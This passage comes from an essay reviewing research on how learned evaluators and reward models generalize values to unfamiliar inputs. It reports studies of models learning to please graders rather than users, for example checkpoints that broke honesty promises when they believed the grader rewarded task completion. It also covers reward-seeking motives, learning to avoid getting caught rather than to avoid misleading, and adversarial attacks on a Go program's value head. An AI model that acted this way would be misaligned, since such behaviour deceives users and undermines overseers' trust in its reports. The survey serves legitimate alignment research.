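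The pictures kept changing, so the details of any one animal could not predict the shocks. This ruled out many of the rival concepts. But "animal", "living thing" and "has eyes" would all have fit equally well, since tools are not alive and have no eyes. Pictures of plants would help show which one people had learned to fear.

Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy (2014) found that the spread of fear also depends on which members of a category are paired with shocks. People who received shocks with typical members became afraid of unusual ones too, but fear of unusual members spread much less to typical ones.

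The learning rule can produce this difference. Suppose a robin activates "bird" with a strength of 2 and its own features with a strength of 1, while a penguin activates "bird" with a strength of 1 and its own features with a strength of 3. After full training on the robin, "bird" has a weight of 0.4, and the penguin scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. After full training on the penguin, "bird" has a weight of 0.1 because most of the weight went to the penguin's own features, and the robin scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But if the penguin's own features had a strength of 2, fear would spread equally in both directions. So this explanation works only if unusual animals have especially strong features of their own.

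Explicit reasoning is another possibility. In 1975 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people how far a disease would spread among the animals on an island, and they expected it to spread more widely when it began in a typical species. Dunsmoor's volunteers may have made a similar inference about shocks.

If values spread in the same way, it matters which example of injustice a child meets first. A child who learns the concept from the case of an innocent man in prison might apply it more widely than one who learns it from an odd clause in the tax code.

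### Mistaking a style for a value

With language models, researchers can test directly whether a learner follows a value or a superficial feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) showed models a series of choices that a user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally. The models then predicted the user's choice when the styles were swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm wrote informally and the fair one wrote formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, and random guessing would score 0.5.

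The values included six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping promises and making up for past harm. Five more, including tradition and universalism, came from Shalom Schwartz's research on values across cultures. For the superficial features, crowdworkers rated a list of possible preferences, and the researchers kept 20 that seemed shallow, had no obviously better side and applied in many situations. They combined these into 400 sets of choices in areas such as healthcare, finance and law.

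Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta made about 105,000 predictions and followed the value only 30% of the time. Every model followed it less than half the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family, and in three of five comparisons they did slightly worse.

More examples did not help either. The score was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 40. We should expect this from underdetermination, because 40 choices in which the value and the style go together provide no more evidence about which one matters than 5 do.

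Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, possibly because their reasoning often mentioned the superficial features. The main difficulty seems to be working out which value the user holds. When the researchers told the models which values the options represented, the models matched them accurately.

A score of 0.30 is not necessarily a failure, since someone who has picked the formal tool forty times may well care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. In their test, people predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user held, so their accuracy doesn't show how often people would infer the value from the examples. The score of 0.33 is stronger evidence of failure, because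 those models had instructions to follow the value.

Among the values, tradition scored 0.51 and universalism 0.42, while keeping promises and self-improvement were among the lowest. The models also rated each value from 1 to 10 for distinctiveness and popularity. Each extra point of distinctiveness was associated with 25% higher odds of following the value, and each extra point of popularity with 14% lower odds. This resembles the two-feature example, where the more strongly represented feature prevailed, although distinctiveness is not the same as strength and the ratings came from the models themselves.

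The benchmark tests only how models learn from examples in a prompt, which leaves their weights unchanged. It shows which concept a trained model tends to pick up from a user's choices, but training a model on the same choices might produce a different result. The newest models tested, the GPT-4.1 family, came out in April 2025, so the scores may not apply to models from late 2026.

### Pleasing the grader or the user

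Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights using a grader's scores as training labels. The grader often scores the model's code by running automatic tests on it. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the labels fit both "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards", so they don't determine which one the model learns.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these concepts by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the style differs between the copies in line with the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader.

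The documents had to include a conflict because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. Similarly, in early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favor it too. Once the documents described opposite preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

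The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader's preferences more when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the models' behavior changed little over the run.

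In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 later on.

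The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Someone who saw only the 9% figure might have concluded that training had made the model honest.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results come from coding tasks and from models without the safety training that a released model normally receives. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations, and the invented documents may have differed in ways that favored one side. The promise experiment is still strong evidence that training can favor the wrong concept of two, because the two copies of each version differed mainly in the documents they were given about the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

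### Would more varied training help?

The usual remedy is to add training situations in which the intended and superficial features predict different labels. This should work for the coin and the right-hand wall, but it may not work for the grader. A feature that means "the grader will reward this" equals the label in every training situation, so a weight of 1 on it fits any set of examples, including the counterexamples that developers add. The intended concept fits equally well only if the grader never makes a mistake, because whenever the grader rewards a bad answer, the label matches the grader's judgment rather than the user's wishes.

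More diverse training could even make the problem worse. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is diverse enough.

For example, suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training across 10 environments. It has about 100 chances to earn reward with a trick that works in only one of them, such as running to the right, and 1,000 chances to earn it by trying to please the grader. If developers spread the same 1,000 rounds across 100 environments, the model has only about 10 chances to earn reward with the trick, but still has 1,000 by trying to please the grader. Arguments like this need testing on real training runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework that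 could help by measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a related process, in which training amplifies traits that the reward does not target. Their formula for it turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

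where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. Suppose 40% of a model's answers sound very confident, and that these earn an average reward of 0.6 while the rest earn 0.5. The covariance is 0.024 and the average reward is 0.54, so one round of selection raises the share of confident answers by 0.024/0.54, to about 44%. Nobody needs to have rewarded confidence deliberately. When Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models, its estimates closely tracked how the traits changed.

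But trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every environment. More varied environments should therefore help both that motive and grader-pleasing displace narrow tricks, though they don't determine which of the two the model learns. The grader's mistakes would favor grader-pleasing, and the model's habits from before training might too.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show how much those habits can matter. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed strategies, where strategy i has share wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ. If R is the average reward of the whole mixture, training changes the ratio between two shares at the rate

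d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = wᵢ(rᵢ − R) − wⱼ(rⱼ − R)

When both strategies earn the highest possible reward r, the right-hand side becomes (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r − R). This is positive if strategy i is already more common and some worse strategies remain in the mixture. The more common strategy therefore extends its lead, even though both earn the same reward. An early advantage for the intended concept can last, as it did with the starting weight of 0.5 in the two-feature example.

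The researchers also built a small model to show how badly selection between strategies can go. They taught it to respond to multiple-choice questions either as "Alice", who answers questions marked A and refuses those marked B, or as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the marks. Reinforcement learning on questions marked A then raised the model's accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on questions marked B fell from 40% to zero because training had selected Alice, who refuses them. Since the researchers designed the model to fail, this shows only that such failures are possible.

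### Is the intended concept simpler?

Some researchers hope that learning will favor the intended concept because it is simpler or more natural than its rivals. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses a version of this idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth's 2020 post "Alignment by Default". An AI system trained on examples of what people value could learn those values, or it could learn to model how the examples were collected, including the labeling mistakes. Modeling the collection process would fit the data better, but people's values might be a simpler concept. If so, adding noise or some other standard penalty on complexity could lead the system to learn the values.

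Byrnes doubts that the concept we want is generally the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading," both of which require a model of what the other person believes. He expects a learner to pick up the version about getting caught first, because getting caught annoys the other person right away. Stopping training early would not help, since the evaluator would have been learning the wrong concept from the start.

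The labels can favor the wrong concept here too. Suppose a child tells ten lies and her parents discover six. Each discovered lie brings a scolding and is labeled −1, and the other four are labeled 0. "I misled someone" is true of all ten lies, while "I got caught" is true of only the six discovered ones. A weight of −1 on getting caught and 0 on misleading fits the labels perfectly, and no weight on misleading alone does. If her parents had discovered every lie, the two concepts would have fit equally well, and with equal strengths each would have received a weight of −0.5.

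To learn to dislike lying itself, the child needs a negative label for lies that nobody discovers. Byrnes's Approval Reward might provide one, since the child could feel ashamed just from imagining what her grandmother would think. A grader that sees only the model's answers has no equivalent way to penalize lies it doesn't detect.

Naturalness doesn't clearly favor the intended concept either. Højmark and colleagues describe the user, the developer and the grader as natural concepts that are useful for any capable model to represent, and they expect these representations to become sharper as models improve. If so, a better world model would make it easier to learn both what users want and what the grader rewards.

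Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is only one of a family of simple motives that would do as well as possible in training. It also says that such motives are far from certain to emerge. Inoculation prompting, for example, might help intended motives score almost as well. In this technique, developers tell the model during training that behavior they would normally disapprove of is acceptable, so that a model that exploits a flawed grader isn't also learning to disobey them.

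A further problem is that what counts as simple depends on how the learner represents the world. One common way to favor simplicity is to penalize large weights, and in the two-feature example, the smallest weights that fit the labels gave the superficial feature a score of 0.8. Wentworth's hope could still be right for a learner that already represents human values strongly, but someone would have to show that the learner does.

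### Using one value to infer another

Another approach uses what is already known about a person's other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He might want anchovies, or he might want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. If we know that he hates anchovies, it is much more likely that he made a mistake.

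The same reasoning can extend to things a person has never faced. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen him near a scorpion. He infers this from values the cousin almost certainly holds, such as staying healthy.

He proposes that the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. If she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake, its value to her is

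(−10 × 0.04) − (−10 × 0.10) = 0.6

An observer who sees only that a woman gets a flu vaccine might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. If the observer also knows what she believes about the flu, they can infer that she wants to avoid it and predict that she would lose interest in the vaccine if it stopped working. This kind of inference could also help with catastrophes that have never happened, because we already know many of the things they would destroy.

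De Font-Reaulx argues that this structure makes human values much more predictable than AI researchers tend to assume. The argument is convincing for vaccines and scorpions, which matter mainly because of their consequences, but it is less helpful when two basic motives would lead to the same action. The accountant may work at the charity because she cares about innocent people or because she wants her friends to admire her, and either motive would also explain why she tells them about the cases. We would learn more from seeing whether she helps with a case when nobody would ever find out.

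## How do artificial reward models and value heads score unfamiliar inputs?

Even an evaluator that has learned the right concept has to score inputs unlike its training data. Those scores are hard to check in a brain, but with an artificial evaluator, researchers can choose the input and compare the score with the correct answer.

### What training leaves open

Most reward models learn from raters' choices between two answers, a and b, to the same question. The model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

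P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

fits the raters' choices as well as possible. Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If a scores 2 and b scores 1, the model predicts that raters will prefer a 73% of the time.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a reward model on raters' choices between answers constrains only the differences between scores. The model would predict the same choice if two answers scored 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to one question would fit the raters' choices equally well, so we can't conclude that a poem with a score of 2 is better than a tax calculation with a score of 1. If raters never saw a certain kind of answer, the comparisons don't determine its score at all.

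A value head learns to predict the rewards that will follow from a state s:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E means the average over what might happen, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards, as before. These scores do have a fixed scale. In a game where a win is worth 1, a loss 0 and γ = 1, V(s) is the probability that a particular player will beat particular opponents from state s. A beginner may have little chance of winning from a chess position that a grandmaster would win. Training therefore doesn't determine the value of states the player never reaches, or of familiar states when the opponent plays in an unfamiliar way.

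*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states that reward models need to be accurate even on states the agent has never visited. It describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent to maximize the reward it predicted. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's actual game score collapsed. An agent that seeks high scores will tend to find the inputs that its evaluator overrates.

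### How accuracy changes

The survey by Liu and colleagues distinguishes between unfamiliar answers, unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar subjects. Its main figures on answers come from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested a reward model that had learned to judge English summaries, and it picked the better of two summaries 72.3% of the time. When they translated the prompts into French, Spanish or German, accuracy fell to 70.3%. When they translated the summaries instead, it fell to 65.7%. (The survey attributes this last figure to random word changes, but it comes from the translations.)

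Translating the summaries reduced the model's advantage over random guessing, which would be right half the time, by about 30%. Machine translation may have caused some of that loss, since it can blur the difference between a good summary and a slightly worse one. The study also tested only one model, which is small by current standards.

LeVine and colleagues found that even random prompts reduced accuracy less than they had expected. If a model can pick the better of two summaries without a readable prompt, it is probably relying on qualities of the summaries themselves, such as fluency. This approach fails when a fluent summary describes the wrong article.

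Some developers don't use a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, they train the chatbot itself on raters' choices, and an answer's reward is implicit in how much more likely the training has made it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two approaches by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. It also tested them on answers written by other models. The implicit reward models did worse than the separate ones in both cases. But *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found that they do worse mainly when the wording changes, and as well or better when the subject changes. Which kind of evaluator generalizes better therefore depends on what is new about the input.

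The evidence on new questions is also mixed. The survey cites a study in which new scenarios and misleading additions to competition math problems reduced performance by an average of 24.9% on one set of problems and 11.8% on another. These averages cover ordinary language models as well as reward models that score each step of a solution. In another study, reward models trained on easy math problems still helped with harder ones. Weighting a vote among many candidate answers by these models' scores gave results 8–10% better than a simple majority vote.

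Reward models seem to carry over better to new subjects that resemble the one they were trained on. A model trained on math did fairly well on physics and chemistry, which use a lot of math, but much less well on psychology and history.

### Evaluators that reason before they score

The reward models described so far output a number directly. A generative reward model first writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict. The survey reports tests in which both kinds, built on the same language model, helped choose among 32 candidate solutions. The generative version raised the share of correct final answers from about 64% to 73% on physics questions, which were outside the training data, and from 62% to 66% on programming. It also raised the share on familiar math problems, from 80% to 87%, so its advantage isn't specific to unfamiliar inputs.

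In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea with value heads. Their evaluators read a partial solution to a math problem and estimated the probability that a particular language model would complete it correctly. To estimate the true probability, the researchers had that model finish each partial solution several times and averaged the results. A standard value head gave its estimate directly, while a generative critic wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score from 0 to 10.

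Standard value heads had about the same error on models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because value heads must produce an answer in a fixed number of steps, and some values take more steps to work out. Generative critics get more steps by writing text. They had smaller errors at every size, and their errors shrank as the models got larger.

The researchers then moved away from the training data:

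| Test problems | Difference from training data | Value head's mean squared error | Generative critic's mean squared error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | none | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier) | mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder) | moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (general science) | high | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage over the value head grew with distance from the training data and then leveled off. But the value head's own error was lower on AIME24 and GPQA than on the problems it had trained on, possibly because the model fails most of the hard problems, which makes failure easy to predict. The table is good evidence that written reasoning carries over to new problems, but not that a standard value head gets steadily worse with distance.

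Reasoning ability alone is not enough either. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for the same estimates and gave it the size and average success rate of the model it was judging. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained critic, which was built on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Without the size and success rate, GPT-5's error rose to 0.164. The researchers conclude that even with them, GPT-5 lacked enough information about what this particular model can do, which their critic had learned from the model's results.

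### Why some networks extend a straight line

Accuracy figures measure how often an evaluator is wrong but don't describe its mistakes. We can describe them precisely for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As an input moves away from the data in a fixed direction, each unit eventually stays on or stays off. After the last unit switches, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

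In experiments reported in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that the networks' predictions become nearly linear almost as soon as the input leaves the range of the training data. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside that range. They also proved that the slope in very wide two-layer networks approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

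Suppose a ReLU reward model has seen answers of 100 to 500 words, and its score rises steadily with length from 1 to 3. If it continues that line, an answer of 5,000 words gets

3 + 4,500 × (3 − 1)/400 = 25.5

although most raters would have stopped reading long before the end. The disgust predictor in the sour-milk example would make the same kind of mistake, because it is a weighted sum and doubles its output whenever its input doubles.

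Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that these networks can learn a linear relationship everywhere if the training data cover every direction. The data don't do this when some combinations of features never occur, as in a photo collection where camels appear only in deserts. Spurious features therefore cause errors here for much the same reason as in the two-feature example.

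Later work found that layer normalization prevents runaway scores. It rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size, so that (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become roughly (−1.2, 0, 1.2). *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that one such layer keeps the average output of an infinitely wide trained network within fixed limits, however far the input is from the training data. In the paper's experiments with networks of ordinary size, the output leveled off instead of continuing the line. Language models normally include layers of this kind, so a modern reward model would probably not give the 5,000-word answer 25.5, though it might still give it a higher score than it deserves.

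### Why others fall back on a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move toward a single value, often close to the best guess possible without using the input. They saw this pattern across eight datasets and several types of network.

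One possible explanation for how networks score unfamiliar inputs is that their trained weights respond strongly only to patterns like those in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from constants that the network adds at each layer, which add up to roughly the best guess it could make without seeing the input.

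One of their tests used networks that predicted rewards. The network saw a picture and could either name one of ten categories or decline to answer. A correct name earned 1, a wrong one cost 4, and declining earned 0. Someone who never looked at the picture would expect any given name to earn

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

on average, so declining is the best choice. As the researchers added noise to the pictures, the network's predictions moved toward these averages and it declined more often. An ordinary classifier, which had learned only to name the right category, almost never declined.

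The fallback value is cautious only if the training labels make it so. Suppose a reward model learns from ratings that average 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. If it behaves like Kang's networks, it will score a bizarre answer at about 4, so that answer could outrank a familiar but mediocre one that scores 3.

The straight-line and constant findings are compatible because Xu's inputs grew larger in a fixed direction, while Kang's pictures and texts became less familiar. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) also treat the findings as separate regimes, and they note that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than a runaway score. Kang and colleagues don't yet know exactly when networks fall back on the constant, and they found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

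### The Go program that misjudged rings

The best-studied example of a deliberately fooled value head comes from Go, in which players capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The value head belonged to KataGo, which plays far better than any human and was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. KataGo plays games against itself to train the value head to predict whether it will win from a given position. It searches possible continuations and uses the value head to evaluate the positions they reach.

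Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat it easily. It let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo left the ring undefended until a single move could capture it. Since KataGo chooses moves by their estimated chance of winning, its evaluation must have rated the ring as safe up to that point.

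More search helped only a little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of its games to the attack, probably because the same value head evaluated those positions. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and other programs.

These positions are legal and look fairly ordinary, so they are not far from KataGo's training data in the way that a noisy picture is. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play training is the cause. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither attacks them, and the value head never receives the label that would correct it. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attack also works on several other Go programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Those programs use the same type of network as KataGo, so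 Tseng and colleagues built one with a vision transformer instead and found that it was vulnerable too.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the new version, it won 92% of games using a slight variation on its old strategy. The developer added more positions, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games by making the ring larger and more oblong.

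The researchers also put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. By the end it could beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defense, beat it 81% of the time. All of these attackers exploited rings, and humans find the variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned to defend particular rings without learning what makes rings vulnerable in general.

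The newest version of KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, and its public training continued in 2025, so the tests don't show how the current version would do.

### Making an unfamiliar object familiar

Another option is to avoid extrapolating at all. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, let a robot keep the reward function it has already learned and translate each new situation into one that this function can handle. For example, a person shows the robot how to put a paintbrush in a backpack. A language model compares this with behavior the person did not prefer and infers an intention, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot later sees modeling clay, the language model decides that it fits the intention, and the robot scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. It treats a toothbrush as irrelevant. In symbols,

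new reward(s′) = R(f(s′))

where s′ is the new situation, f replaces it with a familiar one and R is the original reward function.

In simulations with more than 50 new objects, this method was better than methods that matched objects by appearance or description at predicting which of two robot movements a person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. One of the alternatives used the same language model without an inferred intention and did worse, so inferring the intention seems to help.

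The person never states the intention, so the language model may infer the wrong one. A paintbrush and a sketchbook suggest art supplies, but a paintbrush alone could also suggest "painting supplies", in which case the clay should stay out of the bag. Amin and colleagues say that the language model may choose an intention too broad or too narrow, and that their system can't yet decline to act when the intention is unclear. The simulations also gave the robot a verbal description of every object, which a camera in a messy kitchen might not provide.

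### Which errors are predictable?

Developers can predict some things about an evaluator's errors before they use it. They can often tell from the type of network whether its scores could grow without limit, and they can calculate its probable fallback value from the training labels. They can also expect accuracy to fall on average, by an amount that depends on what is new about the inputs.

It is harder to predict which inputs an evaluator will get wrong, partly because the strangest inputs don't always produce the most overconfidence. LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted increasing numbers of words in the summaries. At first the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. With many more changes, its confidence fell too and closely matched its accuracy. Kang's results suggest an explanation: if two garbled summaries both get roughly the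 fallback score, the difference between their scores is near zero, so the model gives each a probability of about σ(0) = 0.5 of being the better one, which matches its chance-level accuracy. Summaries with only a few changed words are still familiar enough to get confident scores.

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs help only somewhat. LeVine and colleagues built one from the reward model's scores. Given one example with translated summaries and one in English, it would rate the translated one as less familiar about 73% of the time. The figure was 63% for translated prompts.

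Distance from the training data can also be misleading, because whether a distant question has a knowable answer depends on the rule behind the data, which distance does not measure. Rocha and colleagues tested networks on a rippling pattern generated by an exact formula. Someone who worked out the formula could have answered 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. Groups of separately trained networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while distance-based methods rated them as the most uncertain.

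Errors are hardest to predict when something is searching for them, as the Atari agent and the Go attackers were. Even if a reward model is right about 99% of unfamiliar answers, a system trained to maximize its score will search for the other 1%.

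## Do artificial evaluators trained on human text face the same problem?

A wrongful conviction is a familiar kind of input for most modern reward models, because developers usually build them from language models that have already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including court rulings, advice columns and arguments about whom to help. In the comments on Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a reader pointed out that this writing also includes millions of personal anecdotes, along with how the writers felt and how other people reacted. The training text therefore contains people's judgments of many trials, whereas the accountant's sense of pain never labeled a thought about one.

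Raters can also label abstract cases directly. If a chatbot gives two answers about whether to punish a whole class for what one boy did, a rater can pick the fairer one. In the earlier notation, the reward model's score is roughly w·h(x), where the features h(x) are learned from text and the weights w from the raters' choices. The accountant's world model also learned from language, but in Byrnes's theory her weights depend on innate signals, which can't recognize unfairness. Because raters can recognize it, the difficulty Turner described for the genome mostly disappears.

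Predicting people's verdicts is different from sharing them. A historian can know which clothes a medieval law forbade without caring who wore them. Human text helps an evaluator only if the language model represents values in a way that carries over from general statements to particular cases.

### Finding values inside a language model

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, looked for such representations in six open chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They chose ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 800 short texts, half of them about the value and half about something else, and scored every word or word fragment from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. The researchers used 720 of the texts to train a detector that predicts these scores from the activity x inside a chat model:

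P(x) = max(0, w·x + b)

Apart from the constant b and the floor at zero, this is the same weighted sum that learned disgust from sour milk.

The researchers trained the detectors only on abstract descriptions, such as reflections on what curiosity is, and then applied them to stories. In one story, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the detector for the right value tended to give the highest score. The best of the other nine scored 20% to 32% lower on average, depending on the model. The detectors also picked out the right value in explanations of a choice between two actions.

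In Qwen3-8B, one of the models, the matching detectors' scores averaged 0.31 on the abstract descriptions, 0.20 on the stories and 0.29 on the explanations. The signal seems weaker in stories, though the texts also differed in other ways. GPT-4o wrote much of the material, so the detectors may have partly learned how GPT-4o writes about values. However, three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also rated the stories, and their ratings agreed well with the detectors' scores.

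The detectors had to generalize from labeled abstract descriptions to concrete events, the reverse of the accountant's generalization from labeled concrete events to abstract thoughts. In both cases, a weight can carry over only if the two kinds of input share features.

To find out whether the representations affect what a model does, Zhang and colleagues added a multiple of w to the model's activity while it read:

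x → x + αkw

Here α sets the direction and strength of the push, and k is a scaling factor. Pushing toward equality made a model more likely to judge that a story involved equality and to choose the action that favored equality. Pushing the other way had the opposite effect. But the push made no clear difference when the model judged whether an abstract description was about equality.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors, or that the descriptions lie in a region where a push has hardly any visible effect. The visible effect probably depends on how certain the model was before the push. The researchers had removed stories and choices for which the model was already nearly sure of its answer, but most of the abstract descriptions produced near-certain answers. If the probability of answering yes is σ(z) and a push adds 1 to z, an undecided model goes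 from 50% to 73%, but a model at 99.3% goes only to 99.8%. The small effect on abstract descriptions is therefore weak evidence that abstract values are harder to change.

The study also tested chatbots, not reward models. A detector for equality might respond just as strongly to a speech against it. The changed choices are better evidence that these representations can guide decisions, but they don't show how much weight a model gives to equality when nobody is intervening on it.

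### Extending a value by similarity

An earlier paper, *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024), connects representations more directly to learning what people value. In the study, a learning program received a fixed table of how similar various actions are to one another. At each of 1,000 steps, the program chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of fifty and received a reward close to people's rating of that action. The researchers counted how often it chose actions that people considered bad and tested how well it handled actions it had not seen before.

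They give the example of a household robot that steals some candy and gets a penalty. Its owner would like it to conclude that it should not steal anything else either. In the simplest version of their model, the robot has received ratings y₁ and y₂ for two actions, and it predicts the value of a new one as

V(new) = c(y₁ + y₂)/(1 + s)

where c is the new action's similarity to each of the first two and s is their similarity to each other. Suppose stealing candy and stealing a pen both earned −1, and s is 0.5. If the robot's representation makes stealing a purse fairly similar to both (c = 0.6), the prediction is −0.8. If it groups actions by the size of the object and c is only 0.1, the prediction is about −0.13, and the robot may well take the purse.

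Wynn and colleagues trained a program on ten aspects of human values, including ethics, honesty and fairness, using similarity judgments from people and several language models. The closer the judgments were to people's, the fewer harmful actions the program took while learning and the better it generalized. They also ran a simulation in which the similarities came directly from the moral scores the program had to learn. Good performance is unsurprising in that case, so the experiments with real judgments matter more.

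The language models in the study are now old, and newer models may be closer to people's judgments or differ in other ways. The mathematical link between similarity and generalization doesn't depend on the model's age. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations helpful but not sufficient. An evaluator that groups things as people do would also copy some of their mistakes, such as extending a fear of spiders to crabs.

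### Millidge's case for optimism

AI safety researchers have long debated whether an AI system's values will generalize to new situations as well as its abilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect abilities to generalize further than values. A system with a false belief can correct it when its predictions fail, but nothing in the world contradicts slightly wrong values in the same way.

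Millidge took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He points out that a reward model is often just a small layer on top of a language model, yet it works well enough to train a chatbot. He thinks this is because people like to discuss values, so a language model learns about them with almost no extra training while it learns to predict text. Acting effectively in a complicated world, he argues, is much harder to learn.

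He also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes, who disagrees with the conclusion, illustrates the point by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. People can therefore teach an AI system preferences about things that nobody can do yet.

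A proof checker has a fixed standard, but there is no such standard for a good career or a just tax, which weakens the comparison with proofs. Millidge adds that few human problems come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. But in his 2025 comments on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he wrote that almost nobody before the 18th century had a problem with slavery, even though many people saw slaves suffer every day. The slaves themselves surely objected, but if he is right about most other people, a very large error of judgment lasted for thousands of years.

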